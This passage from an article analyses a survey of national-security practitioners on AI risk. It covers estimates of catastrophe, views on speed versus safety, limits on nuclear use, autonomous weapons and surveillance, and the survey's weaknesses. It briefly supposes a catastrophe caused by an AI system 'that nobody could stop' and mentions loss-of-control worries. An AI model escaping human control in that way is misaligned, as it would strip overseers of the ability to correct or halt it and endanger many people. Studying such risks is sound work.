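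In response to a separate question, 26 percent of respondents put the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10 percent or more. This figure does not fit a single frame, because the catastrophe could come from a terrorist using AI to engineer a virus or from an AI system that nobody could stop.

The survey's most quoted result, stated in its foreword, is that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61 percent of the 56 respondents who answered both questions with a specific range. It amounts to about 34 people, under a third of all 111 respondents. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates could be slightly below their own limits. Another 24 percent of respondents said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

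#### Speed, safety and red lines

The practitioners were almost evenly divided on Hegseth's choice between speed and caution. Thirty-eight percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. Only 2 percent strongly prioritized speed. Their community hears race language the most, yet it evidently remains divided, which is some evidence against the strongest claims about the power of that language.

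Respondents also supported limits stricter than current policy. Ninety-six percent wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fifty-six percent would prohibit lethal autonomous systems that act without human authorization, which Directive 3000.09 permits. Fifty-two percent would not allow AI in mass surveillance. The last two limits resemble the restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep and that the Pentagon called a supply chain risk.

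In NSPM-11, the White House worried that a company might switch off or alter a model. In their written answers, many practitioners worried instead that the government lacks the staff to judge what companies tell it, so officials cannot distinguish a real capability from a sales pitch. Keeping a private copy of a model would solve the White House's problem but would not help officials judge companies' claims.

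#### How far to trust the survey

The study's main weakness is its sample. People who accept an invitation to answer 70 questions about AI risk probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do, as the paper acknowledges. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Ordinary intelligence analysts might worry less about loss of control, or might not have thought about it.

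The survey also showed every respondent the answers in the same order, which can favor options near the top of a list. Its sponsor campaigns for stricter rules on AI. These limitations don't account for a result like the 96 percent on nuclear decisions, but a gap of a few points, such as the one between the safety and speed camps, could easily disappear in another sample.

The survey shows that some people with long government careers are concerned about unintended harm, but it does not show how common that concern is. It also shows that people can have this concern while taking China into account. Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. One respondent would have moved money from competition with China to arms control,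 even if that reduced American capability.
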